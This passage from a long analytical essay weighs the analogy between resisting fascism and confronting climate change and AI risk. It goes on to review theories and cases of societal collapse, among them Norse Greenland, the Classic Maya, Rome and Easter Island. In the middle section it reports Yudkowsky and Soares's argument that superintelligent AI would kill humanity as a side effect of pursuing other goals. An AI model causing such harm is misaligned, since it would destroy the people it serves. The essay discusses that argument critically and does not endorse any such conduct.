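Both nonviolent and violent campaigns have succeeded less often since. Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded since 2010, according to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*. Nonviolent campaigns have gone from about twice as successful as violent ones to about four times as successful, but they now usually fail. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth attributes this to cleverer governments and changes in the movements themselves. Chenoweth and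 Shay's *Updating nonviolent campaigns* introduces the 2022 update of the data, which confirms that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen since 2001. The data also show that these campaigns suffer far fewer deaths per person than armed ones, and that incidental violence by protesters has become more common.

Critics object to how the researchers sorted the cases. Three Acres and Cow's blog post *Who benefits from strong but false claims about the empirical success* (2025) points out that "violent" in this data means something close to war, typically with at least 1,000 battle-related casualties, although the researchers later lowered the threshold to 25. The data don't measure riots, sabotage or street fighting, so they can't show whether these tactics help or hurt a mostly peaceful movement. They also cover only campaigns with very large goals, so a refusal like that of the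 Norwegian teachers, who wanted to keep a fascist party out of their schools, would not qualify by itself.

Another problem is that people may choose violence when their situation is already worse. Suppose that any campaign, violent or not, has a 60% chance of success against a mild regime and a 15% chance against a harsh one. If 80% of nonviolent campaigns face mild regimes but only 25% of violent ones do, nonviolent campaigns will succeed 51% of the time and violent ones 26%. These invented numbers reproduce almost the whole gap. Researchers can allow for some differences between regimes, but they can't easily measure everything that makes people take up arms. Peace Science Digest reports that between 1955 and 2013, governments carried out mass killings against 68% of violent campaigns and 23% of nonviolent ones. That could mean that violence provokes massacres, that people facing murderous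 governments are more likely to turn violent, or both.

The Warsaw fighters could not have used these figures to choose their methods. The Germans intended to kill the Jews whether they cooperated or not, and a strike or boycott pressures only a government that wants something from the people taking part.

### What defeated resistance changed

Revolts that failed still saved some people. Lehnstaedt thinks news of the Warsaw ghetto uprising had an enormous effect, and notes 29 other attempted uprisings in occupied eastern Europe. In Novogrudok, in what is now Belarus, the 237 surviving Jews heard about Warsaw on a smuggled radio. They dug a tunnel more than 250 metres long, voted 165 to 65 to use it, and crawled out on 26 September 1943. About 170 escaped, and most of those joined Jewish partisans in the forest. The Warsaw underground had earlier drawn inspiration from a rumour of a successful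 revolt in Novogrudok, though no revolt had taken place there.

Kassow is more sceptical about Warsaw's influence, and says that Jewish leaders in Vilna and Białystok respected the uprising but decided not to copy it. Białystok's underground did fight that August, but only when the Germans came to empty the ghetto. Nearly all ghetto uprisings took place at that point, so some of the later ones would probably have happened without Warsaw's example. The Novogrudok tunnel is better evidence of Warsaw's influence, because people there organised their escape within months of hearing about the uprising.

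The military effects were small. The fighting in Warsaw occupied 24 SS combat units for several weeks, but this made no real difference to a war in which Germany had millions of soldiers fighting the Soviet Union. Until 1 May, the units felt they had to leave the ghetto every night, which gave the people inside a few hours of rest.

Jewish revolts may also have provoked mass reprisals. On 3 and 4 November 1943, three weeks after the Sobibor revolt, the SS shot about 42,000 Jews, including workers from Warsaw, at labour camps in the Lublin district. Historians generally think Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered the massacre because he feared more revolts like those in Warsaw, Białystok, Treblinka and Sobibor. Propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels had already written in his diary that the Warsaw uprising showed what to expect from Jews with weapons.

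The SS would probably have killed most of these prisoners eventually, but Soviet troops reached Lublin less than nine months later, so some might have lived. If the revolts did bring the massacre forward, they may have led to more deaths than they directly prevented, so counting the people who escaped is not enough to judge a revolt's results. The SS is responsible for the massacre, and the prisoners at Sobibor could hardly have been expected to stay and die because of what it might do elsewhere.

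Resistance also changed how later generations remembered the victims. According to Sosnick, official memory of the Holocaust in Israel's early years centred on the Warsaw uprising and credited it mostly to socialist Zionists, leaving out many others who had fought. It also contrasted the fighters with the millions who had supposedly gone to their deaths "like sheep to the slaughter". The fighters had wanted to restore the honour of the Jewish people, but people used their story to shame other victims. This began to change after the Eichmann trial, when the public heard more from survivors who had not taken up arms. In West Germany, many people in the early 1950s still regarded the July plotters as traitors, although the state later honoured them and named schools after the Scholls.

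Kassow also dislikes praising the few fighters at the expense of everyone else. Ordinary Jews in the ghetto smuggled food, ran soup kitchens and collected evidence of what the Germans were doing. The historian Emanuel Ringelblum and about sixty others secretly gathered thousands of documents and buried them in metal boxes and milk cans. Only three members of the group survived the war, but one of them helped searchers find the first boxes in the rubble in 1946.

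## How far the comparison with resisting fascism holds

In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), Andreas Malm uses the Warsaw ghetto fighters to answer climate pessimists such as Franzen and Scranton. He attacks their fatalism, which he thinks helps bring about the outcome it predicts. But he also thinks people should resist even if the fatalists are right and it is too late. The fighters affirmed the value of life when fighting could no longer save their own, and in his view it can never be too late for that. He hopes it won't come to this.

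The argument has three steps:

1. People were right to resist fascism even when they would probably lose.
2. Today's threat resembles fascism in the respects that made resistance right.
3. So people are right to resist today's threat, even if they will probably lose.

The second step is hard to check because resisters had different reasons, and people who just mention the Nazis don't have to say which they mean. Churchill thought Britain would get no worse terms by fighting and losing than by settling at once. The Danes with fishing boats could save particular people. The Warsaw fighters had nothing to gain by obeying, and many wanted to defend their honour. A comparison with Churchill works only if giving up now would gain very little, and one with the Danes only if the effort would save someone.

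Writers on existential risk use the comparison for other purposes. *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* gives the example of someone asking whether you would go back in time and command the army to defeat Hitler even a week sooner, if it meant living in trenches. The question is a good way to make people feel the stakes, but it leaves out the odds. The time traveller already knows that the Allies will win, which nobody knew in 1940.

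Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. According to *Book Review*, a long online review, they cite the Second World War and the avoidance of nuclear war as grounds for hope, because humanity has done expensive and painful things before. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, Soares also urges people to "mobilize an effort" quickly, but doesn't mention the war. Their argument from history is about what humanity can do when it tries, not about fighting on without a chance. It is easier to defend than Malm's claim, but one success doesn't show how likely the next one is.

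The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares Yudkowsky to Churchill in the 1930s. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post named after the book, he replied to a reader who gave Yudkowsky's views on Covid as a reason to be sceptical of his arguments. Aaronson said that Yudkowsky had still been prescient about AI, and that picking at his mistakes about AI would be like nitpicking Churchill's mistakes about German rearmament. That is a fair reason to keep listening to someone who foresaw the rise of AI. But Germany did start a war, while Yudkowsky's main prediction, that AI will kill everyone, is still only a prediction.

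### The wave of the future

In 1940, Anne Morrow Lindbergh, an American writer married to the aviator Charles Lindbergh, published *The Wave of the Future*, a short book that became a bestseller. She thought that Germany, Italy and Russia had learned to use new social and economic forces that the old democracies could not hold back. "The wave of the future is coming and there is no fighting it," she wrote. She did not defend the dictatorships' crimes, which she called scum on the wave. She wanted the United States to stay out of the war and reform itself at home.

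The historian Victor Davis Hanson, quoted by Stanford News (2017), says the Axis governments presented fascism as the future of humankind and convinced both the world and themselves that they could wage a global war. He thinks nothing in their history or rearmament supported that belief. Germany's early successes came in ten border wars against much weaker European states.

George Orwell explained why so many intelligent people made the same mistake. In "Second Thoughts on James Burnham" (1946), he noticed that Burnham, an American political theorist, kept predicting more of whatever was happening as he wrote. Burnham expected a German victory while Germany was winning. When the Soviet army was advancing a few years later, he wrote as if Stalin might soon dominate most of Europe and Asia. Orwell blamed the worship of power: "Whoever is winning at the moment will always seem to be invincible."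 He also thought that dictatorships were prone to enormous blunders, such as Germany's attack on the Soviet Union while Britain was still fighting, because public opinion could not stop them.

This is the most useful part of the comparison, and it doesn't require today's threats to resemble fascism, because the mistake lies in how people judge power. Someone who says that no government will ever restrain oil companies or AI companies may be making Burnham's mistake. *AI Is Not Inevitable* asks whether people can stop building more and more powerful AI, or can only try to "steer" it and hope for the best. Lindbergh offered her readers much the same choice in 1940, when the second option also sounded more realistic.

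Orwell had the advantage of writing after the war, though. People who saw Germany take Austria in March 1938 and predicted that Czechoslovakia would be next were also extending a trend, and they were right. It helps to ask what keeps a trend going. *A Coal Mine for Every Wildfire* (Butler, 2021) cited a Chatham House report that gave the world less than a 5% chance of limiting warming to two degrees. An estimate like that depends partly on politics and partly on physics. The political part could be wrong in the same way Burnham was, especially as renewable energy gets cheaper, but carbon dioxide already in the air will trap heat regardless of politics.

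### An enemy or a by-product

The Nazis killed deliberately. Butler describes humanity's effect on the climate as inadvertent, although the people who benefit from it have prolonged the destruction. Malm stresses their role, and blames capitalism and the owners of fossil fuels rather than human beings in general. *White Skin, Black Fuel*, which he wrote with the Zetkin Collective, a group of anti-fascist researchers, argues that the far right's defence of fossil fuels and its hostility to migrants are necessarily linked. If so, opposing fossil fuels and opposing fascism would partly be the same struggle rather than two similar ones.

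Butler finds plenty of evidence that the two attitudes occur together, but is less sure that they have to. Even if Malm is right, a party that wants to keep a coal mine open is not trying to heat the planet. Similarly, the engineers who build AI don't want everyone to die. The reviewer in *Book Review* also warns against asking whether an AI would "try" to kill people, since in the book's account human extinction is a side effect of a machine pursuing other goals.

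The absence of an enemy removes much of the case for force. A doomed defender may shoot his attackers partly because they are culpably trying to kill him, and a lorry driver or a programmer is not guilty of anything like that. The absence of an enemy also improves the odds in one way. Nobody in the Warsaw ghetto could have persuaded the SS to leave, but people who cause harm as a by-product will often stop if someone pays them, persuades them or changes the law. If the harm is extinction, they would also save themselves by stopping.

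Victory is harder to define for climate movements than it was for those fighting fascism. The Allies could win by forcing Germany to surrender, but nobody can surrender on behalf of everyone who burns fuel. Battistoni (2022) points out in *Is Sabotage a Pipe Dream?* that climate change will never simply end as a war does, so climate movements can't stake everything on the short term.

### Allies and second chances

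Resisters in occupied Europe were part of a much larger war. Literary Hub's *Democracy vs. Autocracy, Cooperation vs. Conflict* quotes a Spanish official who said that no country was following the Germans "in its heart", and explains that most countries able to oppose the Axis eventually did. Much of what resisters achieved depended on countries outside German control. The Danish boats could take refugees to Sweden, and the people who buried the Warsaw archive needed somebody else to drive the Germans out before anyone could dig it up.

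Sweden helped some of the people resisting fascism, but humanity as a whole has no outside country to turn to. The closest equivalent is a government that has not yet acted. The reviewer in *Book Review* thinks China shows many signs of being open to an agreement on AI, and that the United States is the bigger obstacle. Unlike the United States in 1940, which was neutral but wasn't building tanks for Hitler, both countries now have companies taking part in the AI race. Either could still become a powerful ally of people who want to stop it.

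The Allies could also lose battles, as they did in France in 1940 and Singapore in 1942, and still win the war. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is different, because the first superintelligence has to be safe. The reviewer compares this to launching a space probe, which either works or doesn't. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the war's encouraging lesson that a side can recover from terrible defeats applies only until somebody builds a superintelligence. By contrast, Bostrom thought that humanity could eventually recover even from a Nazi-style Reich.

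The comparison fails in the opposite way for climate change, because no single defeat is final. Even if warming passes two degrees, there is still good reason to keep it below two and a half. Malm himself argues that every additional power station or pipeline adds to the damage. This is a better reply to the pessimists than the example of the Warsaw ghetto, because it gives people something to achieve however badly things have gone.

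Butler also makes a more hopeful argument than the one about Warsaw. He calls it an ecological version of Pascal's wager. A radical attempt to modernise society without fossil fuels might eventually fail because of its own contradictions, but it would leave behind a more equal society that no longer depended on fossil fuels, a better starting point for whatever came next. The wager is sound only if the attempt achieves this before it fails. A government that fell after two years of rationing might leave voters less willing to try again.

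### What people knew at the time

Nearly everyone now agrees that Nazism was evil, so comparing something to it can settle the moral question before the discussion starts. People at the time were less united about what to do. Polls showed that most Americans opposed entering the war until Japan attacked the United States in December 1941.

The disagreement about AI is mostly about facts. Hardly anyone defends human extinction, but many people doubt that AI will cause it. Kraus (2025) titled a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, which sums up a common reaction. Aaronson is much less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he thinks that readers who accept even a quarter of what they write will conclude that governments should be more cautious.

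It is also hard to tell how much agreement there is. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) reported that he and Yudkowsky had asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book, and that five gave strong praise. Some members of Congress praised it in private, but none would yet do so in public. He takes this as a sign that people are ready to hear blunt warnings. It may be, but people who agree to read a book for an endorsement are not a random sample, and a politician can praise a book politely without believing it.

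Doubts about the facts matter because a mistaken campaign can do harm. The SS was certainly a danger to the Jewish families that people hid, but people who stop a technology might later learn that it was safe and that they had delayed new medicines for nothing. This risk may well be worth taking if the danger is large enough, but only evidence about AI, not the history of the 1940s, can show how large the danger is.

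Hindsight also affects which struggles people choose for comparison. People who want to encourage others to fight on rarely mention the Austrian socialists who took up arms against an authoritarian government in February 1934 and lost within days. The Spanish Republic also lost, after fighting Francisco Franco, whom Hitler and Mussolini supported, for almost three years. Franco then ruled until he died in 1975.

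Suppose 100 movements each have a 10% chance of success, and ten win while ninety lose. If later generations remember nine of the winners and nine of the losers, half of the movements they have heard of succeeded, and anyone who judges by those movements will put the chance of success at 50% instead of 10%.

People have also drawn bad conclusions from the comparison. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, likened Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser to the fascist dictators before Britain's failed invasion of Egypt in 1956. In 1965, US President Lyndon Johnson defended the war in Vietnam by appealing to what the world had learned from Hitler at Munich. Many of the war's opponents said they refused to be "good Germans" who kept quiet while their government killed people. Both sides of the Vietnam debate used the same history, so no one could tell from it which side was right.

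### Supreme emergency

If a threat is as bad as Nazism, people may conclude that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Battistoni remarks that "faced with extinction, nearly everyone turns out to be a consequentialist". One reader who responded to Butler's essay asked why so few environmental movements would even consider armed struggle, when anti-fascist and anti-colonial movements had done so. The comparison can also support much milder conclusions. Another reader cited Britain's wartime food rationing as a precedent for carbon rationing.

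The political philosopher Michael Walzer gives the best-known account of when a government may break the rules of war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he holds that armies must not deliberately attack civilians except in what he calls a "supreme emergency". The danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people. Walzer thought Nazism was a threat of this kind.

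Walzer's main example is Britain's bombing of German cities. He thinks the bombing may have been justified while Britain was fighting almost alone and had no other way to strike at Germany. After the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, Britain no longer faced that danger, so the exception no longer applied. The bombing continued until 1945, and most of its roughly 300,000 victims died in those later years. Walzer also thinks that leaders who use the exception do wrong even when they have to use it.

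Some critics reject the exception completely. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that deliberately killing innocent people is always murder, whatever it prevents. The philosopher Tony Coady objects that Walzer favours states. If a threatened government may kill innocent people, it is hard to see why a threatened movement may not, and Coady concludes that neither should. The exception is also open to abuse, because frightened leaders can easily persuade themselves that their emergency is supreme.

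Walzer's own example is also weaker than it looks. The Butt Report, a British government study from 1941, found that only about one in three of the crews who believed they had attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. It is doubtful that bombing this inaccurate could have saved Britain, however desperate its position.

Defenders of an exception can reply that it suspends one rule and leaves the others in force. Igor Primoratz, a philosopher who writes about terrorism, would allow attacks on innocent people only to prevent a "moral disaster" such as genocide, and only if nothing else would work and there are very good reasons to expect the attack to succeed. Few people facing long odds could meet this test. If they say their cause is almost certainly lost, they admit that any harm they do for it will almost certainly be for nothing. Honour and protest can't justify making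 uninvolved people suffer either.

Climate change does not easily meet any part of the test. It is not imminent in Walzer's sense, and Butler expects no flashpoint or indisputably clear moment. Peaceful methods are still available in most of the countries that could make a difference. Malm defends damaging property but not attacking people, so he needs a much weaker justification than Walzer's. He still has to show that the damage would do some good, and Battistoni thinks he barely tries. Malm hopes it would eventually lead governments to shut down the fossil fuel industry, but she thinks they are far more inclined to shut down movements.

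Battistoni's historical comparison is the Weather Underground, a group that gave up organising a mass movement against the Vietnam War and turned to bombings. Its members believed about 2,000 Vietnamese civilians were dying every day, so they thought they had no time for slower methods. The war lasted another five years, and the American left was divided at the end of it. She admits this comparison is selective too. But it is a useful warning, because the group was right that stopping the killing was urgent but had no good reason to think its methods would work.

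If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the danger from AI may become obvious only when it is too late to do anything, so waiting until it is imminent could be fatal. Walzer didn't have to face this problem, which leaves a gap in his account. But the gap is a reason to act early, when laws and treaties have the best chance of working, and people who still have those options can't claim to be acting as a last resort.

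Yudkowsky addressed his most drastic proposal to governments. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he wrote that they should be less afraid of a shooting war between nations than of someone violating a moratorium on AI. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* objects that the similar plan in the 2025 book could easily start a nuclear war. *Book Review* answers that the book proposes an international treaty, enforced like any other, and does not support extralegal action.

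That settles who may act, but it doesn't make war less likely. Whether the plan is reasonable depends heavily on how likely AI is to kill everyone. Someone who thinks this is almost certain can accept a substantial risk of a war that many people would survive, but someone who puts the danger at 5% should be far more reluctant. A private person has even less claim to decide that the emergency has arrived, and because of the unilateralist's curse, whoever acts alone is likely to have misjudged it.

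Surveys offer some evidence about who is drawn to extreme action. In *Explaining Radical Group Behavior*, Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011) surveyed 332 people about student protests against tuition fees in Germany, 156 Muslims in India about their group's disadvantages, and 466 Muslims in Britain about British foreign policy. People who thought their group could bring about change were more likely to support ordinary protest and less likely to support extreme action, which included violence. Anger was linked mainly to ordinary protest, while contempt for the other side was linked to extreme action.

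These were surveys of attitudes, so they can't show what caused what. Very few people who express support for violence commit any, and someone could despair of ordinary protest but expect violence to work. Still, the pattern fits the idea that some people turn to extreme measures because they feel they have nothing left to lose. If so, support for such measures is highest among people who have little hope of success, and the measures can't be justified without a good prospect of success. Activists who tell their followers that ordinary politics is hopeless and that their opponents are like Nazis encourage both the despair and the contempt.

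## Societies that failed to adapt to slow pressures

People who resisted fascism knew who was threatening them. Other societies have faced threats that nobody intended and that grew over generations, such as falling rainfall or rising taxes. These threats have no deadline, so people can lose their best chance to respond before they realise they need to.

### What counts as collapse

*Growth and Decline* (Roman and Palmer, 2019) quotes the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here means roughly how many different parts and specialised roles a society has, and how much organisation holds them together. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018) uses the geographer Jared Diamond's definition, which also covers a drastic fall in population over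 a large area and a long time.

Adaptation means changing how people live or govern themselves so that they can still meet their needs when conditions change. Changes that help individuals may end their society. A family that leaves a drying valley for a wetter one has adapted well, but if every family leaves, the valley's society is gone.

### Diamond's four stages

In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, Diamond (2003) describes four stages at which a group can fail to deal with a problem. At the first, people may not foresee the problem because they have never experienced it, have forgotten it, or rely on a false analogy. Norse settlers who reached Iceland in the 870s treated its soil like the heavy clay they knew from Norway, but it was light volcanic ash. They cleared the forests for pasture, and within a few generations, according to Diamond, half of Iceland's topsoil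 had eroded into the sea.

People may not notice a problem when it arrives. The decision-makers may live too far away, or the change may be invisible, like the loss of nutrients from soil. More often, year-to-year swings hide a slow trend.

Suppose rainfall declines each year by 0.5% of its original level, while individual years typically differ from the average by 20%. A farmer who compares the last ten years with the ten before will find a drop of about 5%. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 9% between two decades, so the farmer can't reliably tell whether rainfall is declining. The drop from the decade fifty years earlier is 25%, but few people are old enough to make that comparison.

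People who notice a problem may still not try to solve it, usually because some of them benefit from it. Mining companies in Montana dumped toxic waste into rivers until 1971, when the state made them responsible for cleaning up. Companies then learned to extract the ore and declare bankruptcy before paying for the cleanup. Diamond points out that the few people who profit from such damage fight hard because they have a lot to gain, while everyone else loses too little to act.

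Finally, people may try and fail, often because they started too late. Diamond gives the example of Tasmania's government, which put off paying for a campaign against 32 foxes until just before the breeding season, when they could become 128. (Researchers have since questioned whether Tasmania had a fox population at all, so the example may say more about how hard it is to identify a problem.)

The four stages work better as a checklist than as a theory. Any society that foresaw a problem, noticed it, tried to solve it and succeeded did not collapse from it, so every collapse must involve a failure at one or more of the stages. The checklist can still help people decide what to do. If nobody has noticed a problem, measuring it may do the most good, but if powerful people profit from the problem, better measurements may change very little.

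### Tainter's theory

Tainter doubted that societies destroy themselves by mismanaging their environment. Diamond quotes him as finding it "curious" that complex societies would collapse under the very conditions they are equipped to deal with. His own explanation, in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), is that they run into trouble by solving problems:

1. A society responds to a problem by adding something, such as officials, soldiers, canals or laws.
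2. The addition has to be paid for every year, even after the problem has gone.
3. People try the cheapest and most effective solutions first, so later additions achieve less for the same cost.
4. Eventually an addition costs more than it brings in. The society has no reserves left, and a shock that it would once have survived can destroy it.

By this stage, many people may be better off without the state, and some will stop supporting it. In *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies*, Tainter (1996) argues that a society on this path must either keep finding more energy or collapse.

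Patent data provide evidence for the third step. According to Utah State University, Tainter and his colleagues examined three million patents and found that since the mid-1970s the average team had grown dramatically while patents per inventor had dropped. But a smaller return can still exceed the cost. If an extra researcher costs one unit, hiring one is still worthwhile when the return falls from seven units to two.

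### What the models establish

Nobody has measured the whole curve for a real society, but it is possible to calculate one for an imaginary society. Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, simulate a network of 400 small groups, such as family lines. At first they are all labourers. Some later become administrators, who produce nothing themselves but make the labourers connected to them more productive. In one version, the society's output is:

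E = R × (L + C^1.05)

L is the number of labourers without an administrator, C is the number with one, and R is a random number between 0 and 1 that represents the year's luck. The table gives the approximate output in a perfect year (R = 1) if any two groups have a 10% chance of being connected.

| Administrators | Output | Change per administrator added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | |
| 10 | 471 | +7.1 |
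| 20 | 493 | +2.2 |
| 30 | 491 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 399 | −1.3 |
| 200 | 261 | −1.4 |
| 400 | 0 | −1.3 |

The first ten administrators increase production greatly, and the next ten increase it by a fair amount. After that, each new administrator reduces production, because the lost labour outweighs the gain from better coordination. A society with 100 administrators produces no more than it did with none.

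The imaginary society keeps appointing administrators past the peak because Schunck and colleagues' model makes it appoint another whenever output per group falls below what the society needs. Administrators never return to productive work, so eventually everyone is an administrator and the society produces nothing.

If groups also switch roles at random, and at least one switches per time step on average, the society usually lasts for a very long time. But in the paper's example, the society produced only about half the energy it needed, so "survival" overstates how well it did. Much less frequent switching can hasten collapse.

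Collapse follows from Tainter's assumptions in the model, so his reasoning is consistent, but the model can't show that any real society behaved this way. Schunck and colleagues leave out competition, resource depletion and any deliberate reduction in bureaucracy. They defend the last omission by citing Tainter's view that societies rarely choose to become simpler, which is one of the claims that most needs testing.

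Bardi and colleagues use a different model, in which natural resources feed the economy, the economy feeds a bureaucracy, and all three create pollution. If the resources don't renew themselves, the model's assumptions guarantee that everything eventually declines to zero. More interestingly, the decline is often faster than the growth. Cutting the bureaucracy during the decline doesn't restore the earlier prosperity, because the society has already used up the resources that supported it.

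Bardi and colleagues then plot the size of the Roman army against the state's income in coin and get a loop similar to the one in their model. This is weak evidence, because any two quantities that rise and fall at different times will trace a loop on such a graph, even if they are unrelated.

### Norse Greenland

Norse settlers from Iceland reached Greenland in about 985. They built farms in two areas, the Eastern and Western Settlements, and probably never numbered more than a few thousand. They had left the Western Settlement by the later fourteenth century. The last written record of the Greenland Norse concerns a wedding at Hvalsey church in 1408. By about 1450 they had gone from the Eastern Settlement too.

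Diamond uses Greenland as an example of a cooling trend that people found hard to notice. Measurements now suggest that the settlers there faced more than one pressure. William D'Andrea and colleagues (2011) studied lake sediments north of the Western Settlement and found that temperatures there fell by about 4°C in 80 years, beginning in about 1100. But Boyang Zhao and colleagues (2022), who studied a lake beside farms in the Eastern Settlement, found little cooling and a long drying trend. Drought was dangerous because the farmers needed enough summer hay to feed their animals indoors all winter.

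The sea was also rising. As Greenland's ice sheet grew, its weight pushed the nearby land down and its gravity pulled the ocean towards it. Marisa Borreggine and colleagues (2023) calculated that the local sea level rose by up to 3.3 metres while the Norse lived in Greenland, flooding about 204 square kilometres.

The Norse changed how they lived, so they must have noticed at least some of this. Chemical traces in their bones show that food from the sea, much of it seal, rose from about 20% of the diet of some early settlers to as much as 80% for some later ones. They also manured and irrigated fields. Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) describes a society too attached to European farming to learn from its Inuit neighbours. Diamond is right that the Norse don't seem to have adopted some Inuit techniques, such as hunting seals through the winter ice, but they did not simply refuse to change, since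 they had largely replaced beef and milk with seal.

The Greenland Norse had less control over trade. They paid for iron and other imports largely with walrus ivory, and European buyers could increasingly get elephant ivory instead. James Barrett and colleagues (2020) found that later walrus remains came from smaller animals, probably from hunting grounds farther north. The hunters were apparently making longer and more dangerous voyages for less ivory, a good example of Tainter's diminishing returns in a society with hardly any bureaucracy. From 1349, plague devastated Norway, Greenland's main link with Europe.

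Andrew Dugmore and colleagues (2012) argue that the Norse settlers of Greenland adapted successfully, but that adapting made them more vulnerable. Hunting seals and walrus took many people away from small communities that also had to make hay. When the climate worsened and trade declined together, they had few alternatives left. Archaeologists have found few valuables in the ruins and no sign of a mass death, so many of the last settlers may have left. Their adaptations had helped the colony last more than 400 years, and the remaining families may have been sensible to abandon it.

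### The Classic Maya

The Maya of the Classic period, from about 250 to 900, lived in rival city-states in what is now southern Mexico and northern Central America. Between about 750 and 950, most cities in the southern lowlands lost their kings and most of their people. The last dated monument at Tikal, one of the largest cities, is from 869.

Diamond blames the Maya collapse on a drought in about 800. He says that severe droughts came every 208 years and that the Maya had forgotten the previous one, in 592, because their inscriptions recorded kings' conquests instead of the weather. The evidence from the following centuries doesn't fit this explanation well.

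Minerals in the mud of Lake Chichancanab, in Yucatán, preserve one record of the droughts. Nick Evans and colleagues (2018) used them to estimate that rainfall during the dry period was about half of today's, and even lower at the worst times. Lake mud can't show how much rain fell in a particular season, though, and a wet winter does little for maize that needs summer rain.

In 2025, Daniel James and colleagues published a more precise rainfall record from a stalagmite in a Yucatán cave. Its layers were thick enough to distinguish wet seasons from dry ones between 871 and 1021. Eight wet-season droughts in that period lasted at least three years, and the longest lasted 13, from 929 to 942. A serious drought came every 19 years on average, so most adults would have remembered one and known the danger, but no household could store enough maize for 13 bad years.

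The droughts don't explain everything, because cities with similar climates had very different histories. Northern Yucatán is drier than the south, yet Chichén Itzá and Uxmal flourished there while the southern cities were emptying. Many northern towns could reach groundwater through natural sinkholes, and Chichén Itzá had access to coastal trade. Lamanai, beside a lagoon in Belize, was still inhabited when the Spanish came. At Dos Pilas, the ruling dynasty fell in a war in 761, before the worst of the droughts. *Climate, Chronology, and Collapse* (Hoggarth and Cases, 2016) cites research suggesting that abrupt changes in climate worsen existing political and economic troubles. This fits the uneven pattern better than drought alone.

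The Maya had prepared for drought long in advance. Tikal had no river or lake close by, so its rulers built large reservoirs to catch the rain. David Lentz and colleagues (2020) found high levels of mercury, probably from red pigment, and traces of toxic algae in reservoirs at the centre of the city, so the stored water had become dangerous when people needed it most.

Maya politics made a better response to drought difficult. Kings claimed to bring rain through their rituals, so a long drought discredited the people who were supposed to organise a response. Rival cities also had little reason to share food or stop fighting. Many ordinary families moved away. Several million people still speak Mayan languages today.

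### The western Roman Empire

Rome is Tainter's best-known case and the one with the best financial evidence. Early conquests brought in treasure that helped pay for the next ones. But *Blogging "The Collapse of Complex Societies"* (2014), a series of posts on Tainter's book, recounts that by the early second century Trajan's conquests no longer covered their costs, and his successor Hadrian gave up expansion. The empire still had to defend everything it had conquered, and it paid for this mostly by taxing each year's harvest.

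The Roman Empire had little in reserve for an emergency. When emperors needed more money, they put less silver in the coins. The denarius was almost pure silver under Augustus and about half silver by the early third century. By about 270, the main silver coin was less than 5% silver. Tainter says that constant crises in the third century forced the emperors to double the army and expand the government.

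Bardi and colleagues point out that Tainter's 1988 book never mentions another possible reason for the debasement, the exhaustion of Rome's gold and silver mines in Spain. Mining in the empire collapsed during the third-century crisis. The ore may have been running out, or war may have made mining impossible, so the coins alone can't show that the bureaucracy had grown too expensive.

Romans in the third century saw the problem and dealt with it. Between 235 and 284, the Roman empire had more than twenty emperors and lost large regions in the east and west, which Aurelian recovered by 274. From 284, Diocletian shared his rule with three colleagues, roughly doubled the number of provinces, and made taxation more regular. Constantine later issued a gold coin that kept its value for centuries. The western half of the empire lasted another two centuries after 260, when an observer might well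 have thought the empire was finished.

Tainter argues that these reforms sustained the empire for a time, but that heavier taxes left farmers unable to recover from bad years. The strongest evidence against him is that the eastern half of the empire had much the same taxes and bureaucracy but survived until 1453. Archaeologists have also found signs of a prosperous countryside in several provinces in the fourth century, when by his account high taxes should have been ruining it. The East was richer and its capital was easier to defend, which may have mattered more than how complex its government was.

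Tainter has argued that the eastern empire survived the crises of the seventh century by becoming simpler and cheaper to run. If so, a state can survive by simplifying itself, although the eastern empire did so only after losing its richest provinces. Another objection comes from *How Civilizations Fall*, an essay on "catabolic collapse". The western empire fell in steps over about 310 years, with a period of stability at a lower level of complexity after each crisis. If excess complexity had been the whole problem, the first reduction in complexity should have helped more than it did.

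Lost revenue better explains the last steps of the Western Empire's collapse. After the Vandals captured Carthage in 439, the West lost the taxes of its richest remaining provinces. In about 444, the emperor Valentinian III admitted in a law that taxes could no longer feed or clothe even his existing soldiers, and he introduced a sales tax, but it wasn't enough. As the army shrank, the West lost more land, which left it with less tax revenue to pay for soldiers. Roman expeditions to retake Africa failed in 460 and 468, and the last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476.

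By the time Roman leaders understood their financial problem well, they could no longer solve it. Rich landowners were good at avoiding taxes, and generals often used their troops against each other. Roman and Palmer, who model the western empire through its army size and coinage, argue that preventing decline would have required a high degree of central control. This is almost the opposite of the lesson from Schunck and colleagues' model, in which too many administrators cause the decline. The two models, one of Tainter's theory and the other of his favourite example, could therefore support nearly opposite reforms for the Rome of 400.

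### Easter Island

Diamond opens his 2003 lecture with Easter Island (Rapa Nui). In his account, the islanders cut down every tree, which left them with no wood for canoes and nothing to protect the soil, and their society then collapsed in "an epidemic of cannibalism that left 90 percent of the islanders dead". Many people have since used the story as a warning about the whole planet.

In 2024, Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues tested whether Easter Island's population had collapsed in the 1600s, using DNA from the remains of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950. When a population shrinks drastically, its survivors pass on less genetic variety to later generations. The researchers found no evidence of a collapse. Their reconstruction shows a small population that grew steadily until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders took about 1,500 people and disease killed many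 of those who remained. Fifteen genomes might not reveal a brief or modest decline, but the death of nine people in ten should have left a clear trace.

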